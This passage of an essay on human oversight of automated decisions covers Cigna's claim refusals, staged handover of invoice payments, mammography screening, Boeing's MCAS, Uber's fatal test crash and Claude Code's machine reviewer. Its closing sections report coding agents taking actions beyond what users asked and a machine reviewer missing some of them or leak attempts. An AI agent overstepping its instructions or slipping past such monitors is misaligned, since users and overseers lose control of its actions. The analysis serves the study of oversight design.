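At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 70 doctors for the two months. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that period, which would have given her only about ten seconds for each if she had done nothing else. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manually reviewing each refusal would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he called inefficient.

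Muney also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. If so, Cigna designed rubber-stamping into the process, and habituation had little to do with it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, gradually began rubber-stamping over the course of 50 prompts.

The incentive formula fits better. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, according to a company document ProPublica found. A doctor who signed a wrong refusal would therefore seldom hear about it, which makes B very small. She did hear about her speed, because medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. One patient who did appeal, himself a physician, had been refused coverage for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months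 after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna rejects this account. In July 2023, it described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors, using software that is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm (Cigna, 2023). A fuller reply adds that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the software approves and pays 94% of the claims it checks. Patients have already been treated by the time their claims are checked, and most owe nothing extra after a refusal because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them. A doctor who entered the wrong diagnosis code can send in the right one and get paid automatically. Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

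Cigna has gone further in court, saying in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out each side's position, that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, then sign if they agree.

The exact number of seconds may matter less than both sides suggest. The software has already compared the code with the policy, so a doctor who sees little else will reach the same answer in ten minutes as in one second, much like the Michigan staff who worked from the same averaged wages as the computer. To reach a different answer, she would need information the software lacks, such as the patient's file, which former employees say the doctors never opened. Cigna could fairly reply that for a chemical peel or a vitamin test, there is nothing left to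 judge once the codes fail to match. If so, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and patients who think a doctor has considered their case are mistaken.

Members of Cigna's health plans sued in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their plans promised them a decision by a medical director. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. A judge at this stage must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order does not establish them as fact. On that assumption, the judge found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. He also rejected a reading of the plan that would require only that a medical director "pushes the button", Courthouse News reported.

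The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, also lost the right to sue over PxDx, because Cigna submitted evidence that the system never handled their claims and they offered no evidence that it had. The remaining claims are that Cigna broke its duty to run the plans in its members' interest and that it violated California's unfair competition law.

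The case has since moved slowly. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent three million members. The timetable both sides proposed in August gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut, where the lawyers are questioning the same Cigna witnesses.

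## Is it easier to start with human supervision and add autonomy?

Cigna's doctors were qualified to judge claims but by most accounts had little to judge. When a company starts with human supervision and adds autonomy later, its clerks judge every payment at first. Suppose a company still pays its 480 invoices a day by hand and wants to end up with the same payment agent.

### Handing over the work in stages

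The company starts by recording each invoice decision its clerks make, the documents the clerk opened and the reason for any refusal. A second person rechecks a random sample to find out how often the clerks are wrong. The company needs that error rate to judge whether software that gets 0.5% of payments wrong would be an improvement.

Then the software runs alongside the clerks in what engineers call *shadow mode*. It proposes a decision on every invoice, but the clerks don't see the proposals and the software doesn't pay anyone. Someone later compares the two sets of decisions and investigates each disagreement, since the clerk may be the one who made the mistake. Because the clerks decide without seeing the software's answers, their agreement is independent evidence that the software is right. But the comparison misses forged invoices that fool both the clerk and the software, and it doesn't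 show how suppliers will behave once software is paying them.

Next the software shows its proposal and the clerk decides. Anchoring and automation bias can now affect her decision, so her agreement is weaker evidence than before. The company can still collect some of the stronger evidence by hiding the proposal on, say, one invoice in twenty. Results from this stage also measure the clerk and the software together, and the software alone may perform very differently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Results from this stage therefore don't prove either that the software is poor or that it could manage without the clerk.

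After that, the software acts unless the clerk objects. It might schedule each payment for five o'clock and let her stop any of them before then. This reverses what happens when she doesn't respond. If she is ill, every payment now goes out, whereas earlier none did.

Where the results are good enough, the software pays without human approval any invoice in a class that the company has defined. These might be invoices under €500 from suppliers that the company has paid for at least a year and whose bank accounts haven't changed.

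The company also needs a rule for taking authority back, written before anyone is under pressure to bend it. For example, a class of payments might return to the clerks after two confirmed errors in a month, or whenever the software's maker releases a new version. Such a rule works only if someone keeps checking some of the payments. Suppose a clerk checks 20 random payments a day from a class whose error rate has risen to 1%, and catches 80% of the errors among them. She will find the first one after about six days on average.

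### How many correct payments are enough?

Each move to the next stage should depend on a test. The simplest one counts correct payments. Let p be the software's true error rate, and assume that one payment's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on the others. The chance that n payments in a row are all correct is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

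(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 payments without an error. At 480 payments a day, that takes just over six days.

Someone has to check that each payment was correct, and doing this carefully in those six days takes five people. One reviewer who manages 96 payments a day would need more than 31 days. Reviewers also have to catch errors, because if they approve everything, the software will have a perfect record whatever its error rate. If they catch only a share c of the errors, a run of n payments with no *known* errors gives an upper bound of 3/(c × n) on the error rate. With c at 80%, the company needs 3,750 payments to reach the same bound. If its reviewers did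 as badly as the testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, it would need about 22,000.

The overall count can also hide how few payments of a dangerous class have been tested. Suppose five invoices a day list a new bank account, which is where fraud is most likely. A run of 3,000 payments contains only about 31 of these, and even if all 31 are correct, the error rate for that class could still be 9%. The table shows how long each class would take to qualify by itself.

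| Payments a day in the class | Days to show an error rate below 1% | Days to show an error rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | less than 1 | just over 6 |
| 100 | 3 | 30 |
| 20 | 15 | 150 |
| 5 | 60 | 600 |

At five cases a day, the stricter test takes 600 working days, or more than two years. The company should therefore grant authority one class at a time. The software might be paying routine invoices alone within weeks, while a person keeps approving new bank accounts for years or permanently.

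The company can accept a looser limit on the error rate where mistakes cost little. On a €90 invoice, a 1% error rate costs at most about 90 cents per payment on average, and 300 payments without an error are enough to show that the rate is no higher than that. On a €4,200 invoice, the same rate could cost €42 per payment, many times the cost of a careful check.

A clean run is a hard test even for good software. If the true error rate were 0.05%, half the permitted level, the software would have only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 payments without a mistake. A longer test can allow a few errors, since one in about 4,750 payments, or two in about 6,300, gives the same upper bound on the error rate as none in 3,000. But the company has to choose the length before it starts. If it restarts the count after every failure and tries up to ten batches of 3,000, software with an error rate of exactly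 0.1% has a 40% chance of passing.

The weakest part of this reasoning is the assumption that the invoices are independent. Checking forty invoices from the same printing firm mostly repeats much the same test. A fraudster who learns that nobody checks invoices under €500 will start sending them for €490, which no record of past payments could have revealed.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has the best evidence that a careful handover can work. In standard *double reading*, two radiologists examine each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software to decide which mammograms needed the second radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.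 The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. An analysis of the first 80,033 women found no sign that the software was lowering detection. The question that mattered most took longer to answer, because a missed cancer may not come to light for two years. Doctors call a cancer that appears between two screening rounds an *interval cancer*. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, which appear here with the detection rates given in *Augmentation or erosion?*:

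| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload simply counts readings, nearly nine in ten examinations had only one reader.

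Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". The women screened with AI did have fewer interval cancers, but the difference was about 11 women out of some 53,000 in each group, and chance could easily have produced it. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept screening with AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result only just meets that condition. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size can't show much more than that.

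The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. If the rate of interval cancers had been the same in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

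This is still a much better basis for giving software authority than most organisations have. Women were randomly assigned to the standard arrangement or the new one, and the two ran at the same time. The outcome was based on later diagnoses, so it didn't depend on whether a radiologist had agreed with the software. But the software was given only modest authority. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software never cleared a woman by itself, so the results don't justify letting it do so.

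Elsewhere, software has taken on a whole medical decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. Among 900 people with diabetes, it caught 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease. Its autonomy was limited to one disease in one group of patients, and the researchers had set the results it had to achieve in advance.

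A later version of the software can weaken such evidence, even if the new version is better. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography model on past examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send more of these women to a second radiologist, which is probably good. But the two versions did about equally well on interval cancers, giving the top score to 45.0% and 44.5%. A hospital that updates its software is using a somewhat different arrangement from the one in the trial, so it can't assume that every result still applies.

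### Boeing's MCAS

A company can spend decades adding autonomy to a human-supervised system and still get one addition badly wrong. Pilots have always been in charge of the Boeing 737, and Boeing added automatic functions to it gradually. For the 737 MAX, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

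In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It moved the stabiliser only when two kinds of measurement agreed, and by no more than 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and dropped one of the two measurements, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. Boeing also let the software move the stabiliser repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time.

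Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It reasoned that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser, an emergency pilots already had a procedure for, so they didn't need to know the cause. It also wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The crew pulled the nose up and the software pushed it down again more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

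Boeing then told pilots about the software and reminded them of the procedure, which is to cut electric power to the stabiliser. In March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight cut the power, but they were flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser back by hand. Another 157 people died. Telling pilots earlier might have saved the first aircraft, but the second crash suggests pilots also needed an override that worked in the conditions the software created.

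Boeing had expanded MCAS from a narrow range of situations to a much wider one, relying on assumptions about pilots that it had not properly tested for the wider range. An invoice company would do something similar if it tested its software on payments up to €500, then raised the limit to €2,000 without telling the clerk. She would see fewer invoices and might think it was a quiet week. She would have no reason to look for a fault in payments she believed someone was still approving.

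Taking authority back from MCAS was also far more expensive than withholding it would have been. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time they indicate a problem, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

### The Uber test car

Uber put a person in each of its self-driving test cars because it knew the software would make mistakes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the employee in the driver's seat had failed to watch the road. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she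 had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at this point, in case the alarm was false and so that the employee could take over. If it could no longer avoid the crash after that second, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

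The design therefore relied most on the operator in the last second, when she had the least chance of preventing a crash. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

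Uber had also reduced the supervision. Its cars originally carried two employees, and Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, the company cut this to one. Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat. Managers said they randomly checked the recordings, but Uber could not document how often, and the NTSB found that the company rarely used them. The employee in the car that crashed had driven the same loop 73 times in automated mode. She had recently received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which are not measures of attention to the road.

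The NTSB thinks an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed. Police tested this at the same hour of night, and an officer in the car could see a colleague standing at the spot from 637 feet away, almost ten seconds' drive at 45 miles per hour. The officer knew someone would be there, so an ordinary driver might have noticed the woman later, but even half that distance would have left nearly five seconds.

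Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If none of those trips had killed anyone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three deaths in 50,000 trips. The loop is 11.2 miles long, so that is about one death per 187,000 miles, whereas American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. The record therefore could not rule out a car some 500 times as deadly as a human driver. Employees could also take over during these trips, so some of the software's worst mistakes may not show up as crashes. Uber's drivers only occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from a junction. The software could not predict such crossings, and 50,000 trips prove very little about events that rare.

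Someone who favours the supervised-first route could reply that Uber didn't follow it. The company gave the software control of a car before showing that it could handle a predictable danger, and then removed a supervisor without a test that justified doing so. That is a fair description of Uber's mistakes, but the route still includes a stage in which the software acts and a person watches, and that stage will usually produce long stretches when watching seems pointless. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored the drivers' attention and left Volvo's emergency braking on, all of which would have been useful from the first day of testing.

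### How Claude Code stopped asking

Anthropic's coding agent started with default settings that required a person to approve every file change and every command to the computer's operating system, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The company called this default "purposefully conservative". Users could not start a large task and walk away.

Users began to widen the agent's authority long before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed, and by June 2026, 62% of users had either used that setting or told the program to stop asking about operating-system commands. The share who had written their own rules to let commands run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A user could do this just because she was tired of the prompts, without having to show that the agent was reliable.

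Anthropic first offered its machine reviewer as an option for some customers. On 14 August 2026, it made the reviewer the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans. In October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Large companies could choose for themselves, at least at first.

This change removed a human check for users who had been reading every prompt, but it offered a new automatic check to those who had been bypassing the prompts, so for them it was more like a retrofit. The broadest rules that users had written also no longer apply under the machine reviewer. Users who had chosen their own default kept it unless they agreed to switch, so the people with the fewest checks could continue as before.

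Parts of this handover resemble a careful promotion. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the machine reviewer with artificial cases, and Anthropic improved it in response. Across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The program also goes back to asking the user if the machine reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

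Anthropic used a weak baseline when it asked whether the machine reviewer was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, because by then those users were approving nearly every prompt. If human supervision has already deteriorated by the time a company measures it, almost any replacement will look good. The supervised-first route therefore begins by recording how well people decide while they are still doing the work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to switch to the machine reviewer. The company reports that business customers who used the reviewer completed about 25% more code changes, though they had chosen to use it and may have been more productive anyway.

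### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more hopeful account of the same users, from when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

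Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users move from being in the loop to being on the loop, and they still seem to be paying attention after the change.

The evidence for that last part is thin. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and 9% of turns is still a low rate. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. The rise from 5% to 9% may therefore only mean that users now interrupt the agent when they would once have refused a prompt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those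 who leave after ten.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a large sample, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they would be supplying context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The study doesn't record what they missed, so it can't show whether those were the right turns to interrupt.

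Users also seem to supervise less where the work is harder. On the service that other companies use to build their own agents, some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The agent makes up for some of this. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent can only ask about what it recognises as uncertain, and Uber's software would not have detected a reason to ask until it was too late.

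Programmers are also unusually well placed to supervise from a distance, because they can run and test the code and undo most changes before anyone else sees them. The invoice clerk can't test a payment first, and the money may be gone by the time she interrupts.

### Where the two routes meet

Starting with supervision does make some things easier. The company already has a working point at which to stop a payment, people who understand the work, and a record of how often its clerks were wrong. If the software performs badly at first, no supplier is affected, because its decisions don't yet take effect.

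Promotion by class can also improve the work that stays with the clerk. Suppose the software is promoted to paying 384 routine invoices a day alone, leaving her the other 96, which she can check carefully in eight hours. If nearly all of the day's five errors are among those 96, about 5% of the invoices she reads are wrong, compared with 1% before. A careful check is then worthwhile for her if passing a bad payment would lose her about two hours, whereas before it had to lose her more than ten. This works only if the company has drawn the classes well, which the tests can partly confirm.

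But for the 384 invoices she no longer approves, she is in much the same position as a reviewer in a retrofit. She sees few errors, gets less practice and has other work to do. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same problem, even though they had previously controlled the plant manually. Adding autonomy in stages postpones the problem until the company knows more about its software, but doesn't solve it.

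Companies that start with human supervision don't control how quickly autonomy is added either. Uber removed a supervisor, Boeing enlarged what MCAS could do, and Claude Code's users switched off permission prompts, all to save time or money. There is no similar daily pressure to return authority to humans. Companies can also keep supervision too long, as Waymo did with an early check that its larger fleet had outgrown. A company can resist the pressure to add autonomy somewhat by having someone other than the project's sponsor decide on each increase, and by writing down the evidence for it.

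Withdrawing autonomy from the software also requires enough people to take over its work. If the software goes wrong on a class of 150 payments a day, having people check those payments carefully again takes twelve and a half hours of work every day. A company that cut those hours when it gave the software autonomy will have to find and train new clerks first, or leave the software running in the meantime.

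## Which designs leave a person able to change the outcome?

Suppose the company can pay for only one reviewer. She reads 96 of the agent's 480 daily payments, spending five minutes on each, and catches 16% of the errors if she picks payments at random. She can do much better at the same pace if the company changes which payments reach her and what happens to the ones she doesn't read.

### Sorting payments by risk

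A program could give every payment a risk score and send her the 96 highest. A new bank account, an unusual amount, or a supplier the company has never paid before would raise the score. If the top 96 contain 70% of the errors, and she still catches 80% of the errors she reads, she catches 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all errors. About one in 29 of the payments she reads would be wrong, instead of one in 100, so she would also have more reason to read carefully.

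The score should reflect both the chance of an error and how much money the company would lose if one occurred. Suppose a €90 payment to an old supplier has a 3% chance of being a duplicate, and the supplier would refund nine duplicates in ten. The expected loss is 27 cents. Now suppose a €4,200 payment to a new account has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the company would recover the money one time in ten. The expected loss is €37.80. The reviewer should read the second payment, although it is less likely to contain a mistake.

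AWS recommends sorting the actions of AI agents in general in a similar way. Agents may read data without approval, minor changes need one person's approval, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Fixed rules should set the final risk level, because a language model that reads the same forged invoice as the agent may be misled in the same way. AWS is a vendor and gives no measurements to support this advice.

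A risk score can also be wrong. If the top 96 payments contain only 20% of the errors, the reviewer is back to catching 16% of them, and if they contain fewer, she would do better to pick payments at random. This could happen when fraudsters learn which invoices score low, or when an update to the agent introduces a new kind of mistake. The problem is hard to notice because most of the missed errors are in payments that nobody reads. She catches 2.7 errors a day with the good score and about 0.8 with the useless one, but her manager could easily take the drop as a sign that the agent has improved.

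To tell the difference, she can use ten of her 96 readings to check random payments from the low-risk pile. This lowers her catch rate by at most about six percentage points. The test is slow, because she will find an error in that pile only about once in 33 working days if the score works, and about once in 12 or 13 if it is useless. The company should therefore read many more low-risk payments for a few weeks after any change to the agent or the score.

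A reviewer can save more time with a standing approval, which lets later payments through if they match a pattern she has already approved. AWS says each one should be tied to a specific command, set of values or resource, and be easy to revoke. "Pay the electricity company up to €600 a month, to this account" is specific enough, but "Pay utility bills" would let a whole class of payments through without her review.

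### Leaving time to undo

The agent could prepare payments all day while the payment program holds them as drafts and sends them together at five o'clock. The reviewer can delete any draft before then, and the agent doesn't have to stop for her answer. (Its emails promising payment have to wait until five too.)

A delay gives the company time to discover errors, although it doesn't let her read more payments and the other 384 still go out unread. A program can compare the whole day's drafts and find two payments for the same invoice, or the printing firm may send a corrected bill at three. The right length depends on how people discover each kind of error. If a payment goes to a fraudster, the company may not learn of it until the real supplier asks to be paid, perhaps a month later, so holding the payment until five o'clock won't help.

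The company could hold payments to new accounts for a week and meanwhile write to the supplier at its old address. On the €4,200 invoice it would lose the 2% discount for prompt payment, or €84, so the hold is worth its cost if it saves the full sum more than once in 50 such payments.

Programmers can often let an action happen and review it afterwards, because version control (software that stores earlier versions of files) lets them undo it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's machine reviewer doesn't check edits to files inside the user's project for this reason. But whether someone can undo an action may depend on when it happens. A command that returns files to their last saved version is harmless unless the programmer has unsaved work, which it would destroy. A fixed list of "reversible" commands would miss this difference. Before such a command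 runs, Anthropic now shows its machine reviewer whether there is unsaved work.

An undo period also works only if somebody knows about it. Michigan gave people accused of fraud 30 days to appeal, which did little for those whose notice went to an old address. Some consequences also remain after a decision is corrected. Refunding the money the state had taken from someone's wages would not give back a flat they had lost in the meantime.

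### Approving a plan

In *plan approval*, the reviewer approves a plan once, before the agent carries out its steps. For example, a reviewer could make one decision instead of 212 by approving an agent's plan to pay the 212 invoices that are due this week and match a purchase order, use only bank accounts already on file, and leave disputed invoices alone.

People seem to engage with plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But users may reject many plans over taste rather than safety, and Anthropic hasn't published their reasons. Rejecting a plan also loses no work, since none has been done yet, and people are more likely to have opinions about a plan than about a command to list some files. The figure is fair evidence that many people read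 the plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

People who can edit an agent's plan or step in while it works may still trust a flawed plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 participants supervised an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an old model much weaker than current ones, as it carried out everyday tasks such as booking a trip. Depending on their group, they could edit its plan, step in while it worked, do both, or do neither. The researchers scored from 0 to 1 how well people's trust matched the quality of the plan. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for good plans, but only from 0.03 to 0.27 for the three flawed plans, because many people trusted those too.

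Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered the plans' average quality. Participants partly fixed a plan that had combined two actions into one step, but they also made perfect plans worse.

Even with a top-rated plan, 235 of 717 tasks ended in a wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, which for an invoice could mean paying the wrong account. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. On one task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, even though the plan was correct. When it worked without interruption, 3% to 6% of the results were right, compared with 22% or 23% when people could step in, so being able to intervene helped, but most people still ended up with the wrong trip. Today's agents probably follow plans far better, but plans still leave out details that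 someone has to get right.

Professional developers can make the same mistake. Several participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) checked the agent's plan instead of its code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers with more demanding habits. They had several agents work on a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find gaps. They also wrote down what the agent should *not* do and kept the plan in view throughout because, one said, agents are "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

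For payments, software can do some of this. If the approved plan is a list of invoice numbers, amounts and accounts, the payment program can compare every payment with the list and send any that differ back to the reviewer. That stops the agent from paying something she didn't approve. It doesn't help if a fraudster's account was already on line 140 when she approved the list, so she should still read the riskiest lines one at a time.

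### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the agent's proposal before deciding tends to stay close to it. One remedy is to have the reviewer decide first. Veterinary radiologists who did this agreed with their AI tool less often, but later evidence suggests that deciding first helps in some jobs and does harm in others.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested how the order of information affected 278 people shopping for a hypothetical friend. Participants saw a product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, and then the other. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to turn praise into complaint or the reverse. Whichever source came first anchored people's opinions. The reviews were about equally influential in either position, but the summary had more influence when it came first. Participants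 said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

Choosing a dog leash is very different from approving a payment, but the finding still supports a simple change to the reviewer's screen, so that it shows the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's file before the agent's summary of them.

Deciding first doesn't make people immune. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw an AI system's recommendation and then assessed the case again. On average they moved about half of the way from their own answer to the system's, and the pull was stronger under time pressure. (Moving towards the system is a mistake only when the system is wrong.)

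*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of doctors, found some evidence for the opposite order, consulting the AI first. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75% on diagnostic cases, those who consulted an AI system after forming their own view scored 82%, and those who consulted it at the start scored 85%. Chance could explain the three-point gap between the last two groups. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, the doctors who began with the AI did 8.9 points better (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so following its advice was usually a good idea. The overall score reflects both following good advice and rejecting bad advice. The person who approves payments is there mainly to reject the bad ones, so the case for deciding first is stronger for her than for a doctor who wants help with a diagnosis.

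Asking people to decide first is a *cognitive forcing function*, a deliberate obstacle that makes someone think before going on. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of these with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice and found that they can reduce overreliance, though people disliked the ones that worked best. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) studied people who wrote answers based on a document, and found that making them write their own answer before seeing the AI's did not protect their work from the AI's false statements. When the researchers removed the requirement, the same people relied on the AI more, possibly to make up for the earlier effort. A company that adds a step like this to one payment in five should check whether people rely on the AI more for the other four.

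Adding friction has worked no better when people review plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to say what would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The researchers conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance the most. It did beat the "what if" question, but its advantage over no question was not statistically significant. When they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. This evidence doesn't justify a finance director adding a pop-up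 question to every payment.

An obstacle may work better if it makes the reviewer find a fact herself. Before showing her the account number in the agent's proposal, the screen could ask her to type in the number from the supplier's file, and software could then compare the two. For a new account, she would phone the supplier on a number the company already had. None of these experiments tested that design, but unlike a pause to think, it gives her information that doesn't come from the agent and can show that the proposal is wrong. She does this only for the most important detail, which limits the extra time.

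### Limits that hold without anyone watching

Sorting payments by risk lowers the average loss, and adding a hard limit restricts the worst one. Like the limits brokers must place on stock orders, a hard limit works even when the reviewer is tired or at lunch. The payment program could refuse any payment to an account less than 30 days old unless she has approved it. With five such invoices a day, this would take her 25 minutes. The program could also cap the daily total of all other payments somewhat above the total for the company's busiest ordinary day.

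Anthropic's coding agent has a mode with a stricter version. A machine reviewer never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and the user can't approve them at a prompt. To go ahead, she must leave the mode or run the command herself, which is hard to do by reflex.

A limit also stops legitimate work, and whenever it does, somebody will want it raised. The agent must not be able to raise it, and neither should the purchasing manager whose supplier is waiting. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose that an organisation widen what an agent may do only where evidence supports, among other things, its ability to detect failures, recover safely and keep people in control. They add that having a takeover button doesn't prove that anyone has effective control.

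### Letting a machine review the machine

A machine reviewer can check every action at any hour. Anthropic's version for Claude Code works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each action that reaches it and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

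In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | After the quick filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In all 52 cases, the agent went beyond what an employee had asked for. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%), but with so few cases the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic found the 52 cases because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample excludes actions that nobody noticed, so the 17% doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses mistakes that people also overlook.

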